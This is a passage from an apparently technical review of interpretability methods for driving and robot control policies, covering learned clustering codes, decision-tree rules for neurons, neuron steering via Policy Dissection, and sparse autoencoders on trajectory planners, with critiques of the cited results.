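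### Learning the groups together with the policy

Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, ran a version of that check, along with a different way of forming the groups. They trained the clustering at the same time as the policy. A small network $g$ maps the policy's features $f(s)$ to a point on a plane, and a codebook holds eight reference points $e_1,\dots,e_8$ on the same plane. Each video frame $s$ gets the code of the nearest one:

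$$k(s)=\arg\min_k \lVert g(f(s))-e_k\rVert$$

One loss keeps distances on the plane similar to distances between the original features, and another moves each reference point towards the frames around it. The policy also receives the code as an input.

This map has an advantage over clustering afterwards because it is a fixed function once training ends. A given new frame always gets the same code, so the map also serves as the detector. t-SNE, a projection that researchers often use for such plots, is not stable in this way. When Zhang and colleagues changed its random seed or halved the number of frames, t-SNE rearranged the same network's activations drastically, while their own map did not change.

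The method needs a new training run, so it can't describe a policy already on the road. The extra losses also pull frames with the same code closer together, so they partly create the groups they are meant to reveal. In this respect the codes resemble built-in codes, although no mutual-information term forces them to affect the driving. In tests on easy levels with three random seeds, game scores stayed close to those of the ordinary policy.

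Training made the code more stable in two of the three games. In FruitBot, a scrolling game, the code changed on 28% of steps before training and 11% after. In Jumper the share fell from 58% to 22%, but in Ninja it barely changed, from 27.1% to 26.8%, so stable codes are not always a product of training. The pixel differences between frames in the same group are better evidence of training's effect. They increased in all three games, in Ninja from 88 to 142, which means the trained network grouped frames that looked less alike.

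Fifteen paid evaluators watched clips from each group and rated whether they showed one consistent skill that matched its description. The averages ranged from 4.10 to 4.36 out of 5. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard this measures only plausibility, and two of the groups show why that matters. In Ninja, Zhang and colleagues found that one group's code depended on the wall at the right-hand end of the level, although the obvious name for the group is "approaching the mushroom" because it contains the moments when the character runs to a mushroom there. In one episode without a visible mushroom, the character paced up and down a ledge for a long time and stayed in that group throughout. In Jumper, they erased the carrot that the character was about to touch, and the frame kept its code, apparently because the on-screen radar was enough to determine it. They edited only one frame, but a driving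 group named "waits behind a van" would need the same kind of counterfactual test.

The analyst still has to choose the number of codes. Zhang and colleagues chose eight because most groups then had one meaning, although a few had two.

### Fitting a decision tree to one neuron

A person still has to name each group of activations. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) instead fits a decision tree to each neuron and uses the tree's yes-or-no conditions as the description. The paper applies this method to a pendulum, a simulated running robot and a lane-following car. In the car's policy, a convolutional network reduces front-camera images and passes the result to a small controller, which sets steering and speed. The analysis covers the controller's neurons, eight in most of the designs.

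While the policy drives in simulation, the analyst records each neuron's response $z_t^i$ together with the true state of the car $s_t$. For driving, the state consists of speed $v$, heading $\delta$, lateral offset from the lane centre $d$, longitudinal deviation $\Delta l$, heading error relative to the lane $\mu$, and road curvature $\kappa$. A tree $T_{\theta^i}$ then learns to predict the response from the state:

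$$\theta^{i*}=\arg\min_{\theta^i}\sum_t\big(z^i_t-T_{\theta^i}(s_t)\big)^2$$

The fitting algorithm tries thresholds on every variable, keeps the split that reduces the squared error most, and repeats this on each of the two resulting subsets. Wang and colleagues allow at most three levels and require every endpoint, or leaf, to hold at least 10% of the frames. The conditions on the path to a leaf, joined by "and", form a rule.

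A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose a car drives down the street with the parked van, and an analyst has eight frames, with $d$ in metres to the right of the lane centre and $\mu$ in radians to the right:

| Frames | $d$ | $\mu$ | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| 3, 4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| 5, 6 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 |
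| 7, 8 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.2 |

Neuron A's responses have a total squared error of 0.895 around their mean. Splitting at $d = 0.3$ cuts this to 0.49, and splitting at $\mu = 0.05$ cuts it only to 0.65, so the tree splits on $d$ first. On the side where $d$ is larger, a second split at $\mu = 0.05$ removes the remaining error. The leaf with the response of 0.9 has the rule

$$(d>0.3)\wedge(\mu>0.05)$$

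The car is to the right of its lane and pointing further right, so a reasonable name for this state of neuron A is "drifting off to the right".

Neuron B gets no tree, because no split on either variable reduces its error. Suppose it outputs 0.8 when the van is within ten metres and 0.2 otherwise. A single split on the distance to the van would have explained it perfectly, but the analyst didn't include that variable. A missing tree can therefore mean that the neuron does nothing useful, or that it responds to something missing from the list of variables. It is worse if a listed variable happens to vary with the real cue, because the tree will then give a neat rule based on the wrong variable.

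The real rules look much like the invented one. In the neural circuit policy, one of the designs that Wang and colleagues compared, neuron 1 has two branches, $\mu\le 0.05$ and $\mu>0.05$. Neuron 5 has five, including $(\mu\le 0.06)\wedge(d>0.04)$. None of the variables they used describes another road user, so no neuron could have been labelled "waits behind a vehicle". Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that each rule covers a single moment. A mode such as "slowing for a light, then setting off" would need conditions that extend over time.

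On the road the true state is unknown, so a detector has to infer the rule from the neuron's response. Wang and colleagues train a second small classifier to do this. In the example, a response above about 0.55 from neuron A would indicate "drifting off to the right". When they checked the inferred rules in driving, between 52% and 62% of the conditions held, depending on the network. This is poor for a live mode label, especially as some of the conditions would hold by chance.

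### Measuring how readable the neurons are

Ideally, the policy's neurons and strategies would match one to one. Wang and colleagues propose three measures that test different parts of this match. They have no true list of the strategies, so they use the trees' rules as a substitute. Below, $\mathcal I$ is the set of neurons, $P^i_k$ is rule $k$ from neuron $i$'s tree, $K^i$ is the number of rules in that tree, and $K$ is the total number of rules across all trees.

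The first measure, the concentration of decisions, is the variance of a neuron's response within each of its own rules. For neuron $i$ the average over its rules is

$$V^i=\frac{1}{K^i}\sum_{k}\mathrm{Var}\big[\,z^i_t/Z^i\;\big|\;s_t\text{ satisfies }P^i_k\,\big]$$

where $Z^i$ rescales by the neuron's range, and a network's score is the mean of $V^i$ over its neurons. Lower is better, and neuron A scores zero because its response is constant within each leaf.

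The second measure is the mutual information gap. For each rule $P_k$ it finds the neuron $i^*$ with the most information about whether the rule holds, then subtracts the information in the runner-up:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H[P_k]}\Big(I[z^{i^*};P_k]-\max_{j\ne i^*}I[z^j;P_k\mid P_{k^j}]\Big)$$

Dividing by the entropy $H[P_k]$ makes 1 the best score. $P_{k^j}$ is the rule that neuron $j$ matches best, and conditioning on it corrects for overlap between rules. Rules such as "moving fast" and "moving forward" tend to hold together, so a neuron for one will carry some information about the other, which should not count against it. The exact correction requires probabilities that are normally unavailable, so Wang and colleagues compute a lower bound on the conditional term. In the example, neuron A identifies all three of its rules and neuron B carries no information about any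 of them, so the gap is 1.

The third, modularity, starts from the neuron. It takes the rule $k^*$ that the neuron matches best and penalises information about all the others:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{k\ne k^*}I[z^i;P_k\mid P_{k^*}]^2}{(K-1)\,I[z^i;P_{k^*}]^2}\right)$$

Neuron A scores 0.75, even though its tree is perfect, because its response distinguishes three rules instead of one. The factor $K-1$ also makes the penalty shrink as the number of rules grows. The neural circuit policy has 33 rules, and most of those come from other neurons and so are only weakly related to any given neuron. This is probably why all six driving networks scored between 0.968 and 0.985, a range too narrow for modularity to distinguish them well.

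### Neural circuit policies and their rivals

The six networks use the same kind of camera front end but have different controllers. One has ordinary fully connected layers, and two (GRU and LSTM) are standard recurrent networks, which carry information from frame to frame. The other three (ODE-RNN, CfC and the neural circuit policy) treat time as continuous.

A neural circuit policy has four layers, with sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons, and only sparse connections between them. Its state $x$ changes with the input $I$ as

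$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\Big[\frac{1}{\tau}+f(x,I)\Big]\odot x+f(x,I)\odot A$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed time constant, $A$ a bias, $f$ a learned function and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. Because $f$ appears in the bracket, the input affects how quickly each neuron's state decays. The analysis covers the eight command neurons.

| Controller | Variance (lower is better) | Information gap | Modularity | Rules per neuron | Conditions that held | Driving score |
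|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0124 | 0.135 | 0.970 | 4.88 | 54% | 1.00 |
| GRU | 0.0158 | 0.161 | 0.980 | 3.88 | 62% | 0.92 |
| LSTM | 0.0172 | 0.195 | 0.985 | 4.25 | 52% | 1.00 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.0151 | 0.159 | 0.977 | 5.25 | 55% | 0.42 |
| CfC | 0.0191 | 0.139 | 0.968 | 5.50 | 55% | 0.99 |
| Neural circuit policy | 0.0068 | 0.390 | 0.977 | 4.12 | 60% | 1.00 |

The driving score is the share of the path that the car covered without a crash, over 100 episodes of about ten seconds. The neural circuit policy is clearly best on variance and the information gap, while the GRU has slightly fewer rules per neuron but drove worse. The other two tasks also favour the neural circuit policy. On the pendulum, Wang and colleagues needed 3.45 rules per neuron for it and between 4.70 and 5.00 for the other networks. The results for those two tasks are averages over five training runs,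 but the driving table gives one figure per network with no spread, so small differences in it mean little.

The tree settings also affect the ranking. When Wang and colleagues raised the minimum leaf size from 10% to 20% of the data on the pendulum, the fully connected network overtook the neural circuit policy on the information gap, by 0.380 to 0.343. Most other settings left the top of the ranking unchanged. They didn't report the same check for driving, and they tested whether the scores were stable, but not whether the rules were. Someone who intends to use a rule as a mode label should refit its tree on several random halves of the episodes and check whether the same variables reappear with similar thresholds.

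The strongest evidence for the rules comes from removing neurons. Wang and colleagues read the rules of the neural circuit policy and picked out three neurons that ought to matter little for lane following. Neurons 3 and 4 depend mostly on speed, and neuron 7 has no tree at all. They then removed each of the eight neurons in turn:

| Neuron removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
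| Driving score | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The prediction was right for all three, and every neuron with rules mainly about heading or lane position turned out to be essential. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the prediction was about the result of an intervention. Removing neuron 1 wrecks the driving, which shows that the car needs it, but the test is coarse because the driving would fail whether the threshold on heading error were 0.05 or 0.5.

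Wang and colleagues also ran a study in which ten people saw a camera image with the active rules and guessed which of two steering angles the policy had chosen. They were right 65% of the time with rules from the neural circuit policy and 60% with rules from other networks, with standard deviations of about 6 points. The study didn't test how well people guessed from the image alone, so it can't show how much the rules helped.

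Reading eight neurons this way is feasible. The trees for the neural circuit policy, which only follows a lane, contain 66 decisions in total. For larger networks, Wang and colleagues suggest reading only one narrow layer. They tried this on a Decision Transformer that controlled the running robot and has a layer of 128 relevant units. They warn that so many units produce far too many rules to read, and propose building the rules from the layer's principal components, ten of which explain 82% of its variance. A planner such as GTRS is larger still, and analysts of such models tend to look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of reading single neurons.

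### Finding a neuron by its rhythm and then driving with it

A rule for a neuron describes when it is active. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) focuses on what the car does when someone activates the neuron. The idea comes from experiments on primates, in which electrically stimulating a particular spot in the motor cortex produces a particular movement. Policy Dissection builds a similar map from neurons to movements for a trained network, without retraining it.

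The analyst runs the policy for many episodes and records every hidden unit, along with kinematic attributes such as speed and yaw rate (how fast the car is turning). Short-time Fourier transforms then convert each recording into a spectrogram $\mathrm{SG}$, which gives the strength of each frequency in each short window of time. For attribute $s^j$, the method picks the unit whose spectrogram is closest, on average over $N$ episodes:

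$$m^j=\arg\min_{z}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{N}\lVert \mathrm{SG}(z)-\mathrm{SG}(s^j)\rVert_2$$

Spectrograms ignore small shifts in time, so a unit that leads the car's turning by a few steps can still match it.

The average phase difference $p^j$ between the unit and the attribute, at the attribute's dominant frequency, then gives the direction of the effect:

$$\rho^j = 1-\frac{2\lvert p^j\rvert}{\pi}$$

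This is 1 when the two rise and fall together and −1 when they move in opposite directions. To change the attribute, a person overwrites the unit's output with $c^j\rho^j$. They usually find the strength $c^j$ by trial, though an automatic controller can also set it. Complex manoeuvres take several units at once. Pulling out round a parked van, for example, might take the speed unit together with the yaw unit, set first one way and then the other.

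The matching step always returns a unit, even if no unit controls the attribute. It may also return a unit that only registers the car's turning, since a policy usually receives the car's motion as an input. Overwriting the unit's value shows whether it controls the turn, because a unit that only registers turning won't make the car turn. The same test would improve on the removals by Wang and colleagues. If neuron A in the example causes a correction for drifting right, holding it at 0.9 while the car is in the middle of a straight lane should make the car steer left.

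Li, Peng and colleagues trained a driving policy in 50 scenes of mild simulated traffic and tested it on 20 harder scenes that contained near-accidents. The policy did badly alone. When a person watched the car and intervened through the identified units, the success rate was 95% and the safety cost was almost zero. This success came from the person and the policy together, because the person recognised the danger. Still, it shows that the units give enough control to get a car out of trouble, which is strong evidence that they affect the driving in the expected direction. It doesn't show when the policy would activate those units by itself, so it can't link a mode to its cues.

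### Policies that are trees already

A decision tree fitted to a neuron can misdescribe that neuron. This problem doesn't arise if the policy itself is a tree. Wang and colleagues mention two ways to get such a policy. Some researchers train a tree to imitate the actions of a finished network, but they still have to check how often the two agree. Others build the tree into the policy from the start and train it directly.

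Ordinary decision trees are hard to train this way because a yes-or-no split has no gradient. The usual solution is a soft split, in which a node sends a share

$$\sigma\big(\alpha(w^\top x-b)\big)$$

of the decision down one branch and the rest down the other, where $x$ is the input, $w$ and $b$ are learned, $\sigma$ squashes the result to between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the split is. After training, engineers replace each soft split with a hard threshold on a single variable. The result is readable, but it is no longer quite the policy they trained, so they have to test its driving again.

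The finished tree chooses each action by applying a rule such as "the gap ahead is under eight metres and the vehicle ahead is stationary, so brake". The mode in force is the leaf that the car has reached, so there is no separate detector that could misidentify it. However, the inputs must already be named quantities such as gaps and speeds. A camera-based car needs another network to supply them, and if that network mistakes the parked van for the tail of a queue, the rule will still show correctly how the tree made its decision, but the decision will be based on a false input. Large trees are also hard to read. Three levels give at most eight rules, but ten levels give up to 1,024, and an engineer must then sort the leaves into groups and look for names again.

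## Splitting a planner's activations into features with sparse autoencoders

A rule for a single neuron is useful only if the neuron has one meaning, but neurons in large networks often have several. One neuron in a planner might respond to brake lights, wet tarmac and left turns, and no short rule would cover all three. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a direction across many neurons.

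Suppose a network has only two neurons to represent a red light, a vehicle ahead and a cyclist, and it uses the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. The first neuron's value is −0.5 for both a vehicle and a cyclist, so that value alone can't distinguish them. The two neurons' values together show which of the three things is present, as long as only one is. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and both values are zero. Superposition therefore suits things that rarely occur together, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on this because it is trained to reconstruct each activation from only a few features.

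### Training the autoencoder

Most recent SAEs fix the number of active features directly. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, use this design on a planner of their own. They centre each activation and rescale it to unit length, which gives $\tilde x$, and then compute

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,\tilde x)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{dec}\,z$$

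The encoder $W_{enc}$ computes a value for every feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. Each column of the decoder $W_{dec}$ is a unit vector that gives one feature's direction. The reconstruction $\hat x$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its value in $z$.

In the example with two neurons, the encoder's rows could be the three directions. Without the rescaling, a vehicle ahead gives the values (−0.5, 1, −0.5) for the light, vehicle and cyclist features. Setting $k=1$ keeps only the vehicle feature, and the decoder returns exactly (−0.5, 0.87).

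Older SAEs keep every positive feature and add an L1 penalty on the sum of their values. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes this design for a language model and calls it vanilla. The number of active features depends on the penalty's weight, which the analyst has to tune.

TopK has a weakness of its own. A feature that never gets into the top $k$ has no effect on the reconstruction, so training never improves it and it stays dead. Gagvani and colleagues use a remedy called AuxK, which gives the dead features a separate job. If $r=\tilde x-\hat x$ is what the reconstruction missed, the dead features have to produce an estimate $\hat r$ of it, and the full loss is

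$$\mathcal L=\frac{\lVert \tilde x-\hat x\rVert^2+\tfrac{1}{32}\lVert r-\hat r\rVert^2}{C}$$

where $C$ is a constant that normalises the error. A feature counts as dead after 500 training steps without activating. Motzkus and Bernhard instead reward dead features for having higher values before the selection, until some of them get into the top $k$. This revives the features, but it doesn't direct them towards anything that the dictionary is missing.

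### Choosing the layer and the size

The choice of layer determines what the features can explain. Motzkus and Bernhard look for a layer that combines all the planner's inputs, feeds the scorer directly and has a moderate number of dimensions, about 256. They chose the layer just before the scorer in both GTRS and iPad, a planner that repeatedly refines a small set of proposed paths. Because this layer holds a separate vector for each candidate path, an analyst could compare the features for the path that stopped with those for the path that carried on in the example of the street with the parked van.

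An SAE can reconstruct a layer almost perfectly and still ruin the policy. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenVLA, a VLA for robot arms. The SAE at layer 16 explained 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but replacing the activations with its reconstructions cut the success rate on simulated tasks from 68% to zero. OpenVLA builds each movement from discrete steps, so a tiny error can change the chosen step, and the errors accumulate as the arm moves. $\pi_{0.5}$, a robot-arm VLA with continuous outputs, kept a success rate above 95% at every layer tested. An analyst therefore has to measure how well a driving policy drives with the SAE in place.

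Motzkus and Bernhard did this for twelve SAEs on GTRS, which scores an EPDMS of 0.524 without one. The table shows nine of them:

| Variant | Features | $k$ | Dead | Explained variance | Ego correlation | Ego probing | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 16 | 7.8% | 0.965 | 0.710 | 0.823 | 0.485 |
| TopK | 128 | 32 | 8.6% | 0.981 | 0.757 | 0.845 | 0.418 |
| TopK (chosen) | 256 | 64 | 0% | 0.995 | 0.845 | 0.910 | 0.497 |
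| TopK | 1,024 | 64 | 6.9% | 0.990 | 0.801 | 0.893 | 0.510 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 128 | 4.5% | 0.992 | 0.760 | 0.903 | 0.552 |
| Matryoshka | 256 | 64 | 23.8% | 0.990 | 0.615 | 0.882 | 0.494 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 16% | 0.996 | 0.785 | 0.911 | 0.524 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 16.3% | 0.873 | 0.532 | 0.444 | 0.151 |
| Matryoshka and archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 22.1% | 0.905 | 0.536 | 0.640 | 0.238 |

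A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the activation from the first few features alone, which pushes general features to the front of the dictionary. An archetypal SAE restricts each feature's direction to a weighted average of real activations.

The EPDMS column is the most surprising. The planner scored lower with the 128-feature SAE than with the 64-feature one, even though the larger SAE explained more variance. With the TopK SAE with 1,024 features and $k=128$, the planner scored higher than the untouched planner, even though no features had been removed. Reconstruction errors alone can evidently raise or lower the score substantially.

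The ego columns measure how well the dictionary represents the car's own speed, acceleration and route command. Ego correlation takes the best-matching feature for each of these variables and averages the strengths of the correlations. Ego probing trains simple classifiers on the features and scores them as

$$S=0.5\,F_{cmd}+0.5\,R^2_{ego}-0.2\,\max(0,\;a_{sc}-a_{random})$$

where $F_{cmd}$ is the accuracy (as an F1 score) for the route command, $R^2_{ego}$ the fit for speed and acceleration, and $a_{sc}$ the accuracy in guessing which recording a scene came from. The last term penalises memorisation, but only lightly. The chosen SAE's score of 0.910 is compatible with a classifier that identifies the recording up to 45 percentage points more often than chance. Both measures also favour dictionaries that describe the car's own state, which the planner already receives as an input. An SAE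 that is good at separating vans from queues would get no credit for it.

Researchers disagree about how wide an SAE's dictionary should be. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the dictionary should be wider than the layer, and Motzkus and Bernhard define an SAE that way. Yet they settled on 256 features, and Gagvani and colleagues used 384 for a layer of 384 dimensions. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, also matched the dictionary to the layer, because wider ones had far more dead features and were only about as easy to interpret. But Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, found that wide dictionaries and sparsity did most to give each feature a single meaning. Driving and robot datasets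 may be too repetitive to fill a wide dictionary. However, a dictionary no wider than the layer can't fully undo superposition, so some of its features will probably still mix meanings.

### Features that memorise a recording

A readable feature is useless as a mode label if it responds to only one recording. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the archetypal SAEs failed for this reason. NAVSIM has several scenes from each recording, and sometimes the same place on different dates, so averages of real activations tend to represent particular places.

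Swann and colleagues measured the problem in robot-arm VLAs. At one layer of $\pi_{0.5}$, they classified 98.4% of the features as memorised after training on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks. After training on DROID, which has 1,545 tasks, the figure at the same layer was 94.9%. Four statistics for each feature determined the classification:

- coverage $c$, the share of episodes in which the feature activates at all
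- onset count $o$, how many times it switches on in an episode where it is active
- peak activation $a$, averaged over those episodes
- run length $\ell$, how long it stays on each time, as a fraction of the episode

For LIBERO, the fitted classifier was

$$P(\text{general})=\sigma(-4.20+1.89\,o+1.80\,c+0.52\,a-0.36\,\ell)$$

Suppose two features peak at 0.5. One stays on throughout a single episode out of a hundred and has a 0.08 probability of being general. The other switches on briefly twice in every episode and has a 0.84 probability.

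The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Swann and colleagues fitted the classifier to only 30 hand-labelled features. Their labelling rules also already used several of these statistics, so the classifier's perfect accuracy on LIBERO features held out one at a time is partly circular. The statistics take little computation, though, and *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reuses them to compare robot policies of different designs.

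For a driving policy, coverage should count separate streets, because ten recordings of the same parked van provide little more evidence than one. Run length transfers less well to driving, because a car can wait at a red light for a whole twenty-second recording, and a feature that stays on throughout may still be general.

### Naming the features of GTRS

Motzkus and Bernhard clustered features that tend to activate on the same scenes, then named each cluster by looking at the scenes that activated it most strongly. One cluster responded to junctions and lane markings, another to following other road users and a third to straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Colour shouldn't affect how a car follows another, so the dictionary has probably split one driving cue into several features by appearance.

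They also ranked scenes by attribution, to find those where a feature mattered most to the chosen path. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the path's score $R_{out}$ and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_i=\frac{z_iw_i}{\sum_j z_jw_j}\,R_{out}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight in the output. To find the pixels that contributed to one feature, they set the relevance of all other features to zero and continued propagating relevance back to the camera image.

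In one scene, this showed that features 191 and 170 both highlight the car ahead, but at different moments. GTRS receives two frames side by side, and each feature highlights the car in a different frame. Labels based only on top-activating scenes would probably have been "car ahead" for both.

The pixel maps can also be misleading. Weather and lighting features have no single location in the image, and the car's own speed doesn't appear in the image. Some features respond to everything except a particular object. In GTRS, the convolutional layers tend to produce high relevance at the centre of the image, which can hide the real signal.

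A simpler check is to remove a whole input. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera from iPad's inputs, its features did not change, and they found no measurable gradient from the output to that camera. Any explanation of iPad's behaviour that relies on the rear camera must therefore be wrong.

### Linking features to the scoring heads

Because GTRS has separate scoring heads, an analyst can ask which features affect which part of the driving score. Motzkus and Bernhard call the resulting map of links a circuit. Testing every feature by removal would take too long, so they first estimate the effect of feature $i$ on head $h$ with a gradient:

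$$\alpha_{h,i}=\frac{\partial f_h}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i-\bar z_i)$$

This approximates how far the head's output $f_h$ depends on the feature having its present value instead of its average, $\bar z_i$. They then take the most promising candidates, actually set each one to its average and measure the change in the output:

$$I_{h,i}=\mathbb E\big[\,\lvert f_h(z)-f_h(z^{(i\leftarrow \bar z_i)})\rvert\,\big]$$

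Finally, they keep a link if its effect exceeds a set fraction of the largest effect on that head.

When they applied this to the "car ahead" features, they found that every head depended on them. Some of these links make sense, since a car ahead limits progress and marks a path that is safe to drive. The link from feature 58 to the traffic-light head is the suspicious one, because feature 58 represents a car ahead rather than a traffic light.

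The circuit gives limited support for this finding. The threshold is relative, so running the method on one group of features leaves every head with at least one link to that group, however weak. The measured effect also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a car ahead makes the head predict compliance or a violation. Testing an image edited to show a close car and no junction would settle this. The error may also matter little on this benchmark, where GTRS already obeys the lights in 99.9% of cases.

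For rejected paths that were likely to hit the car ahead, the same features had a much stronger effect on GTRS's heads for collisions and time to collision, which is a better sign that the features affect planning in a sensible way.

This kind of analysis works less well on iPad, whose scoring function produces mainly an overall score. Even in GTRS, the rule-keeping heads are awkward to analyse because they score the absence of a violation. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest looking at the scenes these heads score lowest. They also recommend that future planners score violations directly and then invert the result.

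### Removing three features from GTRS

The circuits also suggested what to remove. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it and influenced several heads themselves. Motzkus and Bernhard set all three to zero in every scene, without retraining the planner:

| Measure | SAE in place | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
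| Ego progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Drivable area compliance | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction compliance | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Traffic light compliance | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The car became more cautious, and the EPDMS rewards giving up some progress to stay on the road. Progress has 5 of the 16 points in each stage, so a 0.1 drop in progress lowers the stage score by about 0.03. A plan that leaves the road scores zero, while one that stays on it gets most of the available points. Giving the progress head less weight might have a similar effect and would be a useful comparison.

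The comparison with the untouched planner, at 0.524, is less impressive than it looks. The TopK SAEs in the earlier table ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 with nothing removed, a wider spread than the gain of 0.096. Part of the problem is that GTRS was running on reconstructed activations throughout. Jin and colleagues avoid this by keeping the original activation $h$ and adding only the change that the edit makes:

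$$h'=h+W_{dec}\,(z'-z)$$

With no edit, $z'=z$ and the policy is exactly the original one.

Motzkus and Bernhard report the result on NAVSIM's evaluation data but don't state which data they used to choose the features. If they used the same scenes, some of the gain may come from choosing features that happen to suit those scenes. They could rule this out by choosing the features on one set of recordings and testing their removal on another.

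They also don't report removing random features as a control. This control matters because the effect of random removals can differ greatly between models. Jin and colleagues found that removing a randomly chosen feature in one layer of $\pi_{0.5}$ cut the success rate by an average of 23.4 percentage points, while random removals in OpenVLA made almost no difference. For GTRS, a fair control would remove many random sets of three features that are about as active as the chosen ones. If few of these sets raised the EPDMS to 0.593 or higher, there would be much stronger evidence that the improvement depends on the chosen three.

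The result also doesn't justify the claim of improved "closed-loop" behaviour, because NAVSIM scores separate four-second plans and the planner never has to drive on from its own mistakes. Motzkus and Bernhard call NAVSIM an open-loop benchmark in their own introduction. They have shown that the three features affect the plans and that the plans score better without them. A car that makes less progress might still cause trouble in moving traffic, for example by holding up the cars behind it.

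### Finding the route and speed in a single-camera planner

Gagvani and colleagues built a smaller planner for their analysis, the Simple Monocular Trajectory Scorer (SMTS). It uses one front camera and collects all the information for planning in a single vector of 384 numbers, the query. The query's starting value comes from four seconds of the car's past motion and the route intent (straight, left or right). Four transformer blocks then update it with information from the image. From the final query, SMTS generates 50 five-second paths, predicts each one's distance from the human driver's path and picks the one with the smallest predicted distance.

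SMTS is simple, but it performs well enough to be a fair test case. Its average displacement error on the Waymo end-to-end dataset was 1.40 metres, compared with 1.48 for a version of GTRS, and its average human rating was also better.

They trained an SAE on the query after each block, with $k=24$, and analysed the SAE from the last block. Of its 384 features, they set aside 125 that activated in fewer than 0.5% of scenes and one that activated in more than half. They linked any two remaining features whose on-off patterns had a correlation of at least 0.35, and counted each connected group of three or more as a cluster. This gave four clusters, with 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. The scenes that activated these clusters most showed slow straight driving, slow left turns, fast straight driving and slow right turns, respectively.

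The clusters are fairly stable. At a threshold of 0.40, the same four remained, along with two tiny ones. A clustering method without a threshold gave 94.3% of the features the same label as before. But at a threshold of 0.20, almost all the features merged into one cluster.

To test the clusters, Gagvani and colleagues assigned each scene to its most active cluster and each cluster to its most common route intent. This recovered the intent in 98.3% of scenes overall, with 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. These figures imply that always guessing "straight" would be right in 78% to 89% of scenes. More importantly, the route intent is an input to the query. The planner must keep that information to follow the route, so recovering it is weak evidence that the SAE revealed anything new. The same goes for the split between slow and fast driving, because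 the car's past speed is also an input.

The clusters also leave out more than half of the dictionary's 384 features, including those with the most reliable effects on curvature and sideways movement.

Gagvani and colleagues checked how much the features depend on the image by recombining the inputs. They ran each of 9,000 images with all three route intents and two past motions, one stationary and one at a steady 6 metres per second. They then used analysis of variance (ANOVA) to divide the variation in the features among the inputs and their interactions. An interaction is variation that depends on a particular combination of inputs, such as a left-turn intent mattering more at a junction.

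| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Intent and past motion together | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image and intent together | 7.2% |
| Image and past motion together | 6.9% |
| All three together | 4.4% |

The image alone accounts for 14.3%, and its interactions add another 18.5 points. The other two-thirds does not depend on which image the planner saw. So the features do more than copy the route and speed, but they mostly reflect the car's situation rather than the scene in front of it.

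The shares also depend on the design of the test. A wider range of speeds would change the share for past motion, and some combinations make little sense, such as a left-turn intent where no road goes left. The table adds up the variation over the whole dictionary, so it can't show whether a few features depend almost entirely on the image. Repeating the calculation for each feature separately would show this, which matters when looking for a traffic-light feature.

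### Edited images and steered features

Counterfactual edits test that dependence for particular cues. Gagvani and colleagues ran an object detector on each image and had a vision-language model propose one suitable edit from a fixed list. An image editor then made the change, and they reran the planner with the same past motion and route intent. The 1,000 scenes yielded 615 edited images, including 193 where a green light became red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign.

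In one scene, turning the light red sharply changed a few features and switched the planned path from straight ahead to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path. These are the study's strongest results because only the image changed. But the editor sometimes made unintended changes, as when it added an oddly placed stop sign to one scene and also warped the street and deleted parked cars. In another scene, a clearly visible stop sign barely affected the path. Editing something irrelevant, such as a shopfront, would show how much of the response comes from the editing itself.

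The next test was whether the same features cause braking. To steer feature $j$, they raised its value in steps:

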